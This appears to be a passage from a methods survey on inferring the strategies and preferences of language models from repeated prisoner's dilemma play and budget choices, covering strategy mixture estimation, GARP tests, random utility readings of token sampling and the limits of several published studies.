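A *strategy* for a repeated game is a plan that gives a move for every history the player might face, but a single game reveals only a few of those moves. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player could face any of 349,525 histories, and one game shows its move at only ten of them. Each history is in effect a test item, and the players' own moves determine which items come up. Two strategies that differ on thousands of histories can therefore produce identical games.

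### A probe with two defections

C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. *Tit-for-tat* opens with C and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* plays C until the other player defects, then D for the rest of the game. *Win-stay-lose-shift* opens with C, then repeats its last move if the other player just cooperated and switches if the other player just defected.

Against an opponent who always cooperates, all three strategies cooperate in every round, as does a player who cooperates unconditionally. If two copies of a model cooperate from start to finish, their play is therefore consistent with all four strategies. An opponent who always defects is more informative, but tit-for-tat and grim trigger still look the same, because each cooperates once and then defects in every later round.

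A researcher who controls the opponent can plan its defections. Here the opponent defects in rounds 3 and 5.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | **D** | C | **D** | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | C |

Both players move at the same time, so the opponent's first defection can affect the player's choices only from round 4. In that round every strategy except always-cooperate defects. Tit-for-tat cooperates again in round 5 because the opponent cooperated in round 4. Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift would both keep defecting as long as the opponent cooperated, grim trigger because it never returns to cooperation and win-stay-lose-shift because defecting against a cooperator counts as winning. The opponent's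 second defection, in round 5, separates these two strategies. Both players defect in that round, which counts as losing, so win-stay-lose-shift switches to cooperation in round 6 while grim trigger keeps defecting.

With only six rounds, a single mistake can make one strategy look like another. A tit-for-tat player who mistakenly defects in round 5 produces CCCDDD, the same record as grim trigger. If the opponent plays five more rounds, C, D, C, D, C, a player who makes one mistake in any of the eleven rounds still fits its own strategy better than any of the other three. The researcher should not tell a language model that the opponent follows a script. If the model's moves can't affect later rounds, defecting always scores higher, and a model that works this out will defect regardless of how it would play against an opponent that responds to its moves.

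### Estimating a mixture of strategies

In most experiments the opponent is another player, so researchers have to use whatever histories arise. They usually analyze these with the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) and Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) introduced. SFEM is a mixture model like those in the previous section, with strategies as the decision rules.

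In a repeated game, the move each strategy prescribes depends on the history so far, including the player's own earlier moves. With an error rate of 10%, the tit-for-tat record in the table, CCCDCD, has a likelihood of 0.9⁶ = 0.53 under tit-for-tat and 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.06 under grim trigger, which prescribes defection in round 5. The likelihood is also 0.06 under win-stay-lose-shift, even though that strategy's row in the table differs from tit-for-tat's in two places, because a win-stay-lose-shift player who cooperated by mistake in round 5 and met a defection would defect in round 6, as the record shows. The probe therefore favors tit-for-tat by only 9 to 1 over either rival.

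*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) applied SFEM to the choices of both people and GPT-5.2 in an experiment where they played each other. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Some participants could not chat with the model, some could chat before each game, and some could chat before every round. The table shows the estimated share of each strategy for GPT-5.2 and the percentage of rounds that came after someone had defected.

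| | No chat | Chat before each game | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Punish for two rounds | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Rounds after a defection | 47% | 16% | 16% |

All five strategies cooperate until someone defects, so only the rounds counted in the last row can separate them. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the estimates changed because GPT-5.2 faced different histories, not because it switched strategy. This is plausible, since the model cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games in every condition. But the model may also have been following a plan that it or its partner had announced in chat. About 10% of the contributions to chats before a game stated a grim-trigger rule, compared with under 1% when the players could chat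 every round. There are too few informative rounds to tell which explanation is right.

The 90% figure for tit-for-tat is also less certain than it looks, because an estimated 40% of the human participants always defected when there was no chat. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger make the same moves against a player who always defects.

### What the list and the length of play change

Economists have fitted as many as 24 strategies to choices in this game. Anwar and Georgalos used six (the five in the table plus always-defect) because a long list would overfit short histories. They also tried lists that included random choice and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection, and reported the list with the best Bayesian information criterion.

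Leaving a strategy off the list can also lead researchers to mislabel the players who follow it. Suppose a grim-trigger player meets one defection, after which the opponent cooperates for the rest of the game. This player's choices fit win-stay-lose-shift perfectly. If the list includes that strategy but not grim trigger, researchers would conclude that the player would return to cooperation after a round in which both defected, when in fact the player would keep defecting.

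Longer games show how a player responds to more histories, but they also give the player time to change. In early tests, Llama 2 played 100 rounds against an opponent who always defected. When its prompt included the whole history, it defected consistently after five to ten rounds, then drifted back toward cooperation and cooperated fully after about round 50. Researchers who stopped at round 20 would have concluded that it retaliates, while those who looked only at the last 20 rounds would have concluded that it cooperates unconditionally. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, the model kept defecting to the end.

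### Asking for the whole plan

Researchers can also ask for the strategy itself, as Iriberri and colleagues did when they had people choose in advance when to stop in a centipede game. A full plan for ten rounds is too long to write down, but many well-known strategies consist only of a first move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so five questions are enough to get the whole plan.

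| Situation | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | C | C | C | C |
| Both cooperated | C | C | C | C |
| I cooperated, they defected | C | D | D | D |
| I defected, they cooperated | C | C | D | D |
| Both defected | C | D | D | C |

The last two questions are enough to separate all four strategies. Both concern what the player does after defecting, a position that a cooperative player may never reach in an actual game. A researcher can ask a language model each question many times in fresh conversations, which gives five cooperation probabilities instead of a single label.

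The questions limit which plans the model can express. Five yes-or-no answers can describe only 32 strategies, none of which depends on the number of past defections or on whether the round is the last. The model may also respond oddly to an invented history in which it made moves it would never have made.

A stated plan may not match play either. In the chats with GPT-5.2, speakers who said they would cooperate if the other did kept their word 94% to 98% of the time when the condition arose. Those who threatened to punish a defection did so only 50% of the time. Strategies differ mainly in how they respond to defection, so the least reliable statements were the ones that would have helped most in telling strategies apart.

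### Early applications to language models

The Llama 2 result comes from *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), one of the first studies to apply SFEM to language models. The researchers first checked that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 could answer questions about the game's rules and history. They then tested the models in 100-round games against opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and scored how similar the models' moves were to each of eight strategies. Unlike ordinary SFEM shares, these scores need not add up to 100%.

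Llama 3 looked most like grim trigger against every opponent. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 looked like grim trigger against opponents who usually defected, and like always-cooperate against those who cooperated more than about 60% of the time.

Random opponents defect often, but they make it hard to tell grim trigger from always-defect. An opponent who cooperates half the time first defects in round 2 on average. Grim trigger then defects for the remaining 98 rounds, so the two strategies differ in only about two moves out of a hundred. The switch to always-cooperate is also a reason to doubt that the list of eight strategies is complete. A model that cooperated whenever its opponent had cooperated in at least seven of the last ten rounds would show roughly the same switch without changing strategy, and that strategy was not among the eight.

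Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used machine learning instead of SFEM. They simulated games by players following always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, with and without a 5% error rate, and trained several classifiers to identify the strategy. The best classifier, a neural network that processes the moves in order, was right about 94% of the time on the noisy games. They then applied this network to ten-round games between language models and kept only classifications with a probability above 90%.

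Win-stay-lose-shift was the strategy most often inferred for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were split mainly between always-cooperate and win-stay-lose-shift, while those for Mistral Large were spread across all four strategies.

These figures are hard to interpret. When a game fitted several strategies, the researchers counted it under each of them, so a game of unbroken mutual cooperation counted towards always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. The list left out grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent defects, so some of the players labelled win-stay-lose-shift may have been using it. The paper's conclusion also contradicts its results by describing the Llama model as frequently defaulting to always-defect.

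The 90% filter doesn't help with these problems, because the classifier, like a mixture model, divides all its probability among the listed strategies. A game can therefore pass the filter and still look very little like any of them. The 94% accuracy has the same limit, because it describes performance on players who follow a listed strategy.

### A change of units that changed the choices

Many of the same researchers then ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). Five models played 10,000 games, each between two copies of the same model. The researchers told both copies that the game would last ten rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimize: 2 each if both cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and, if only one defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for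 the cooperator. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by one of ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran every version in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number only changes the game's units. The best responses and equilibria stay the same, so an agent that cares only about the expected penalty should behave as before. An agent following any of the four strategies above should also behave as before, because none of them refers to payoffs. A change in behavior would therefore be evidence against all of these candidates, but the test can't distinguish between them.

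Cooperation changed in every model.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range in round 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 18 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 31 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 37 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 5 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 76 points |

Ten rates will always differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce between the highest and lowest rates. No shuffle matched the real gap for four of the models, and very few did for Claude. Differences in how the games unfolded can't fully explain the gap either, because the models had no history to respond to in round 1.

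The direction of the change also differed between models. Grok cooperated much more at high scales than at the lowest one, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Averaged over the five models, cooperation varied by only 15 points, less than it did within three of the models.

Han and colleagues point out that the prediction of no change holds only if the stated penalties are all the agent cares about. The story and instructions stayed the same as the penalties grew, so a model with another motive for cooperating might give that motive less weight at higher penalties. But a simple trade-off of this kind should usually push cooperation steadily in one direction, so it would not produce the pattern in Grok's choices. Grok cooperated 82% of the time at a scale of 0.25, 63% at 0.5 and 81% at 1, then fell again from 88% at 10 to 65% at 100 before returning to 87% at 1,000.

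Number formatting might also explain why cooperation changes when payoffs are scaled. In a small check on Gemini, writing the same payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about one point, while a tenfold change in the payoffs changed it by nearly ten points. The cause of the scaling effect remains unknown.

The prompts may also have confused the models. Each prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Qwen did so at every scale, cooperating 80% of the time when called selfish and 7% when called cooperative. The researchers suggest that in a story about an interrogation, "cooperative" might mean helping the police rather than one's accomplice. If so, some games that look like unconditional defection came from a model that was cooperating with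 the police. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also listed penalties but wrongly told the model to maximize its reward, so differences between languages may come from the wording.

### One rule, several or none

Han and colleagues compared each player's ten moves with always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. They counted a strategy as a fit only if it matched all ten moves, given the history that occurred, and they recorded every strategy that fitted. The shares below come from the paper's totals for 24,000 player records (two per game), which include games by a sixth model that the paper reports separately.

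| Strategies that fit a player's ten moves | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Exactly one | 23% |
| Several | 17% |
| None | 60% |

Nearly all the records in the first row fit always-cooperate or always-defect. Only about 190 of the 24,000 fit tit-for-tat alone or win-stay-lose-shift alone. In almost all the records that fit several strategies, the player cooperated throughout and the partner gave them no reason to stop.

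The researchers also used a neural network to choose a single label for each record. Of the records it labeled tit-for-tat, 95% fitted no strategy exactly, and the figure for win-stay-lose-shift was 97%. A study that published only the labels would have reported thousands of reciprocating players based on at most a few hundred clear cases. Han and colleagues write that their procedure "is not an identification of the strategy a model is running".

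The models differed greatly in how closely they followed the list. The small scales in this table are 0.01 and 0.1, and the other eight are larger.

| Model | Exactly one fits, small scales | Exactly one fits, larger scales | Moves in ten that break the nearest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 10% | 8% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 32% | 16% | 1.1 |
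| Qwen3 235B | 72% | 54% | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 45% | 17% | 0.7 |

A player who tossed a coin each round would deviate from whichever of always-cooperate and always-defect fit its choices better about 3.8 times in ten, and somewhat less often if four strategies were compared. Claude and GPT fit the listed strategies only slightly better than such a player would. Their error rates are also slightly above 20%, the rate at which the neural network's accuracy on artificial players had fallen to 81%.

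The share of games that fit exactly one strategy can fall without play becoming less orderly. Grok's share dropped from 45% to 17%, yet its average number of violations also fell, from 0.9 at the smallest scale to 0.4 at the largest. Grok was cooperating more, so more of its games fitted several strategies at once. The three classes should therefore be reported separately.

The researchers also described play without using a list of strategies. They measured *reciprocity*, the effect of the partner's last move on the player's probability of cooperating, and *persistence*, the effect of the player's own last move. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. Persistence was larger than reciprocity in every model, slightly in Claude (0.29 against 0.24) and by a wide margin in Qwen (0.75 against −0.10).

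That could mean that the models tend to repeat their own moves, but a mixture of strategies would have the same effect. If a model always cooperated in half its games and always defected in the other half, the pooled data would show a persistence of 1, even though its moves never depended on its previous ones. This explanation is likely for Qwen, because it responded in opposite ways to the two personality instructions.

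### Whether to use a fixed list

Economists chose these strategies because people use them, but a language model may not play anything similar. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Kasberger and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms often sustain cooperation with a strategy that humans hardly ever use, in which a player switches its move after winning as well as after losing.

Language models also show patterns that the usual lists miss. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of a ten-round game and never in round 10. This makes sense because nobody can punish a defection in the last round. A player who followed tit-for-tat until the last round and then defected against a cooperative partner would fit none of the four strategies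 that Han and colleagues used. A perfect grim-trigger player would also fit none of them in many games. The 60% of records that fit none of the four could therefore contain a good deal of consistent play.

Choosing from a list of strategies makes descriptions of models comparable and possible to refute. Tit-for-tat specifies a move after every history, so one wrong move in an error-free record is enough to reject the claim that a model plays it. Looser summaries are harder to test. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after the other player had cooperated and after it had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash the rates were 84% and 0.3%, which the paper compares to grim trigger because the model almost never forgave. But tit-for-tat never cooperates straight after a defection either. The two strategies differ in what they do once the opponent goes back to cooperating, and these percentages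 don't isolate those rounds.

A list of strategies can also suggest explanations for strange results. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after the other player cooperated and 22% after it defected. Affonso writes that this matches no known heuristic. However, a player using win-stay-lose-shift who has just defected will defect again if the other player cooperated, and cooperate if both defected. Llama had usually just defected, so this strategy could explain the pattern. Separating the rounds by Llama's own last move would test that explanation.

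The objection is therefore strongest against methods that must choose a strategy from the list, such as a classifier with four labels or an SFEM estimate with no check on how well the chosen strategy fits. Exact matching avoids the problem because it can report that no listed strategy fits. But it also reports no match when a player follows a listed strategy and slips once in ten moves, so it cannot distinguish that player from one who follows an unlisted strategy without error. Han and colleagues have published their transcripts, so other researchers can add grim trigger and last-round defection to the list and see how many of the unmatched records these strategies explain.

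## Testing whether any stable preference fits the choices

In Han and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the records fitted none of the four listed strategies. Before adding more strategies, a researcher could check whether any stable preference would produce the choices. For choices from budgets, economists can test this exactly without a list of rules. Choices that vary from one draw to the next require other tests, which depend on assumptions about the noise.

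### Choices that no preference can explain

Suppose a model spends $100 a week on apples and bread, and prices change between the two weeks.

| | Apple | Loaf | Model buys | Cost of that basket | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 20 apples, 40 loaves | $100 | $65 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 45 apples, 10 loaves | $100 | $80 |

In week 1 the model could have bought the second basket and had $35 left for more food. If it prefers more food to less, it must like the first basket better. In week 2 it could have bought the first basket with $20 to spare, so it must like the second one better. No stable preference fits both choices.

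The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of choices. A basket is *directly revealed preferred* to every other basket the chooser could have afforded when she bought it. Basket *x* is *revealed preferred* to basket *y* if one or more of these direct comparisons link *x* to *y* in a chain. GARP requires that if *x* is revealed preferred to *y*, the chooser never bought *y* when *x* cost strictly less.

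The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them all. The proof looks for a utility level *u* and a positive weight λ for each choice, such that for every pair of choices *s* and *t*

*uₛ* ≤ *uₜ* + λₜ × (cost of basket *s* at prices *t* − cost of basket *t* at prices *t*).

In the example, this requires *u₂* ≤ *u₁* − 35λ₁ and *u₁* ≤ *u₂* − 20λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −35λ₁ − 20λ₂, which is impossible when both weights are positive.

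The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how far choices are from satisfying GARP. The researcher picks a number *e* between 0 and 1 and counts a basket as affordable only if it cost at most *e* times what the chooser spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.80, because just below that value the week 2 comparison no longer counts, and removing that one comparison is enough to remove the contradiction.

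An index of 1 does not guarantee that GARP holds. If the model had bought 33⅓ of each good in week 2, that basket would have cost exactly $100 in week 1. The choices would still violate GARP, but the index would be 1 because the slightest reduction in *e* would remove the week 1 comparison. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proves that such ties have zero probability if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range, the chooser spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on its own prices and budget. Asking each question in a fresh conversation helps meet the last condition.

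### When passing is informative

Random choices can also satisfy GARP. In the two-week example, the model violates GARP only if it spends less than a third of its money on apples in week 1 and less than a third on bread in week 2. A model that divided its money at random would do both one time in nine, so it would pass 89% of the time.

Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate choosers who pick a random point on each budget line, and calculate for every test the share who violate GARP. The higher the share, the more *power* the test has. With the 25 budgets that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP. Random choosers also provide a benchmark for the index. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 25,000 simulated random choosers had an average index of 0.60.

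People usually do much better than that, though most still violate GARP at least once. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports data on 154 consumers who each faced 50 budgets. Only 20 satisfied GARP across all 50, but the average index was 0.87.

A test with high power against random choice can still have low power against simple habits. A model that always spent its whole budget on the good with a particular name would satisfy GARP perfectly, because its choices would maximize the amount of that good. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that even worms choose as if maximizing utility, and stresses that such consistency neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning.

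### Why the test needs no correct answers

Most tests of language models compare answers with an answer key. DTBench, for example, relies on experts to say what each decision theory recommends. Andrews points out that a GARP test needs only the model's own choices, so a researcher can generate any number of budgets without anyone labeling the right answers.

He also argues that such a test is exhaustive. If 25 choices satisfy GARP, some utility function explains all 25, so no further analysis of those choices could show that they are inconsistent with maximizing utility, though adding new choices could reveal an inconsistency.

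But, as with the ultimatum offers, passing does not show which utility function the choices maximize. A model that consistently maximizes something harmful passes as easily as one that maximizes its user's welfare.

GARP also does not test beliefs. Andrews describes a stricter test by Echenique and Saito, which checks whether one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money can explain a series of portfolio choices. He found no published use of it on language models. Even that test would not distinguish CDT from EDT, because buying a portfolio neither affects nor predicts which state of the world occurs, so the same purchase is best under both theories.

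### Budget choices from GPT-3.5 onward

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 points to divide between two goods, at 25 different pairs of prices. They repeated this 100 times for each of four kinds of choice, and gave the same tasks to 347 people. In 81 to 95 of the 100 repetitions, depending on the kind of choice, the model never violated GARP.

The researchers then fitted a utility function with two parameters. The weight α measures how much the chooser cares about the first good relative to the second, and ρ measures how readily the chooser gives up one good for the other when prices change.

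| Choice between | Index: GPT | Index: people | α: GPT | α: people | ρ: GPT | ρ: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets* | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Money now and in a month | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

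*Here α is the weight on the larger of the two possible payoffs.

People's parameters differed from one kind of choice to another, but GPT-3.5's were nearly the same in all four, whether the good was tomatoes or money for a stranger. Dividing the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys would produce almost exactly these parameters. If a point buys two units of meat or one of tomatoes, this rule puts two thirds of the points into meat and ends up with four times as much meat as tomatoes. In general, the ratio of the amounts is the square of the ratio of what a point buys, which is what the fitted utility function predicts when α and ρ are both 0.5. The match doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 used this rule, but it shows that a chooser could score almost perfectly while ignoring what the goods are.

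Consistency also depended on how the choices were presented. The original prompts gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues instead wrote "Y points = 1 unit", without changing the budgets, the average index fell to about 0.9 in three domains and to 0.70 for sharing money. When they offered 11 fixed options, it fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. Both changes also reduced people's consistency, but by a smaller amount.

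The study used only two goods, so any inconsistency had to include a direct reversal between two choices, like the one in the shopping example. With three or more goods, a chooser can prefer bundle *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* without any direct reversal. A two-good test can't test for this kind of inconsistency.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored at least 0.994 on both, and multiple-choice options no longer lowered their scores significantly. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, still had trouble. Qwen's score on the risk tasks fell from 0.98 to 0.90 with fixed options, and to 0.74 when a single prompt contained all 25 tasks.

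Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of various ages, genders and occupations. These personas never significantly changed the index, but in a separate set of games they changed the models' choices in 36% of comparisons. A model might therefore be consistent under every persona but pursue a different objective under each. Andrews recommends testing consistency within a fixed role, and cites a study by Wen in which expert roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

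### Random utility and token sampling

GARP treats each choice as definite, but a language model may choose differently when it is given the same question again. Economists handle this variation with a *random utility model*, in which the chooser assigns each option *i* a fixed value *Vᵢ*, adds a random amount εᵢ, and takes the option with the highest total.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster prove that token sampling has exactly this form. Let *uᵢ* be the model's score for token *i* and let *T* be the temperature. Software that added *T* × εᵢ to each score and picked the highest total would choose every token with the usual probability, provided that the ε's were independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. The probability that such a draw is below *x* is exp(−exp(−*x*)). The proof has four steps:

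1. Token *i* wins if εⱼ < εᵢ + (*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*)/*T* for every other token *j*.
2. For a given εᵢ, the probability of this is the product of exp(−exp(−εᵢ) × exp((*uⱼ* − *uᵢ*)/*T*)) over all the other tokens.
3. Multiplying by the density of εᵢ supplies the missing factor for token *i* itself. After the substitution *t* = exp(−εᵢ), averaging over εᵢ means integrating exp(−*Kt*) from zero to infinity, where *K* is the sum of exp((*uⱼ* − *uᵢ*)/*T*) over all tokens.
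4. The integral is 1/*K*, which equals exp(*uᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*uⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens. This is the model's sampling probability.

The result holds for any token in any text, even a recipe, so it isn't evidence that a model has preferences. The scores within one prompt automatically rank the options, so that ranking isn't evidence either. Whether the model has a stable preference depends on whether scores from different prompts are consistent with each other, which Buchanan and Foster tested separately.

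### Six tests on twelve models

Researchers asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Seven were open-weight models, so the researchers could read their scores for each answer directly. For the other five (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), they mostly estimated choice probabilities by sampling answers repeatedly. A perfect result on each test is 1.

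| Property | What a perfect model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Always answers with one of the letters offered | 0.76 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | Favors a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | Favors X over Z if it favors X over Y and Y over Z | 0.86 to 1 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better | 1 for all |
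| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Eleven models scored at least 0.957 for transitivity, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857. A model that chose at random in the last of the three comparisons would score 0.5, so even the lowest score is well above chance. But a model that chose only by risk and ignored return would pass both the monotonicity and transitivity tests, a weakness they share with GARP.

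Several models failed the reflexivity test badly, nearly always picking the same letter when given two identical portfolios. To remove this bias from the other tests, the researchers asked each question in both orders. For example, suppose the letter A scores 1.5 higher than B in the original order and 0.5 lower after the portfolios swap places. The effect of the portfolios is half the difference between 1.5 and −0.5, or 1.0, and the effect of position is half their sum, or 0.5.

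Position seldom matters when one option is clearly better. For the open-weight models, the researchers counted how often position decided the answer, meaning that the model chose the same position in both orders. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the portfolios were about equally attractive. Items that separate two similar rules are often close calls, so position bias can distort those items most. The high transitivity scores are for choices corrected for position bias, but a user who asks a question once gets the uncorrected choice.

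Every model also fell short on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Within a single prompt, the odds between A and B don't depend on the score for C, but adding C changes the prompt, which changes the scores for A and B. An independence score of 0.12 on one comparison would mean that adding the useless third option had changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. The model's order of preference can stay the same after such a change only when the preference is strong.

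### Measuring and installing a risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function,

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a positive β means that the model is risk-averse. All twelve models were, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a portfolio with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation, and another with a 10% return and a 25% standard deviation. By the formula, the riskier one is better if β is below 4/589, or about 0.0068. Qwen should therefore take it, and Ministral should take the safer one.

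This difference disappeared when the researchers reworded the same options as a compact table. Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, so it should also take the riskier portfolio. It went from the most risk-averse of the seven open-weight models to the fourth most risk-averse. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. A single β summarizes a model's choices well for a given wording, but it is not a fixed trait of these models.

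The researchers also tested whether their method could recover a preference they had put into a model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B so that the gap between its scores for A and B matched the gap implied by a chosen β, then measured β on portfolios not used in training.

| Target β | Measured β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The measurements are very close to the targets, but both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals that these standard errors imply, contrary to what the paper says. The experiment shows that the method works when a model has a utility function of the assumed form, but not that it would detect a model following some other rule.

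It also shows that a model can have the correct risk attitude without making stable choices. An earlier version of the training hit both targets about equally well, but the models scored 0.59 and 0.36 for independence of irrelevant alternatives. The final version explicitly penalized models when an option's position or the presence of irrelevant options affected their choices, and raised these scores to 0.80 and 0.95.

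### What token probabilities add

Reading a model's scores for the two options directly shows how strong its preference is, without repeated sampling. In the open-weight models, the average gap between the scores was 4.2 when return traded off against risk and 6.1 when one portfolio was better on both counts. At temperature 1, a model with those gaps would choose the favored option 98.5% and 99.8% of the time. A researcher who drew 20 answers would get the same one all 20 times in 74% of tests in the first case and 96% in the second, so she could rarely tell the two cases apart.

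But the score for the letter "A" combines the value of the portfolio with the effects of its position, its label and the wording. The letters may also receive only part of the probability. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave about a quarter to tokens that were not valid answers.

Scores are less useful once a model reasons before answering. If the reasoning ends in favor of B, the final score for "B" will be high mainly because the model is repeating that conclusion. To learn how strongly the model favors B overall, the researcher has to sample its reasoning many times. Buchanan and Foster describe what they measured as a model's preference before it reasons.

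Reasoning can change the results in either direction. Four small models all showed stronger position bias when told to explain their choices first. But Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning followed the axioms of expected utility much more closely. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) also found that models were less incoherent when they had time to reason. However, its results from varying the details of forced choices suggested that earlier studies had overstated how coherent models' values are.

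### One ranking or several

Transitivity can be defined in more than one way when choices are probabilistic. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that variability alone does not make a chooser irrational, and that researchers need a standard for how far the probabilities must favor one option before they attribute a preference. Buchanan and Foster required only that the favored option be the more probable one.

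A stricter standard is *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model chooses X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time each, it must choose X over Z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Suppose it chooses X over Y 80% of the time, Y over Z 80% of the time, and X over Z 60% of the time. It passes the weaker test but fails this one. If the choices came from fixed values plus Gumbel noise, the two 4-to-1 odds would multiply to 16 to 1, and the model would choose X over Z 94% of the time.

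*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied the stricter standard to many combinations of models and datasets, including dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. It rejected the hypothesis of fixed values with independent noise in nearly all of these combinations. As the title suggests, a model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions.

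A model that switches between consistent rankings can produce a cycle in its overall choices. If it ranks the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY one third of the time each, it chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two thirds of the time each. Every choice follows a consistent ranking, but no single ranking describes the model. Mixture models have the same ambiguity, and the remedy is again to put several comparisons to the model in one conversation.

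A single ranking may still predict most of a model's choices, because predicting which option a model will favor is much easier than predicting how often it will favor it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a separate ranking to each of seven models in each of four subject areas, such as countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices that weren't used to fit them. This accuracy doesn't settle whether the rankings express the models' values.

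### Two warnings about noise

A random utility model makes assumptions about the noise as well as the values, and two results from economics show how this can mislead researchers.

Apesteguia and Ballester showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that some random utility models cannot recover risk attitudes. Suppose a chooser can take $40 for sure or an even chance of $100 or nothing. A common utility function is (1 − exp(−*rx*))/*r*, where *x* is the payoff in tens of dollars and a higher *r* means more aversion to risk. If we add standard Gumbel noise, the chance of taking the sure $40 rises and then falls as *r* increases.

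| *r* | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Chance of choosing $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $38 | 53% |
| 0.4 | $17 | 68% |
| 3.7 | $1.90 | 53% |

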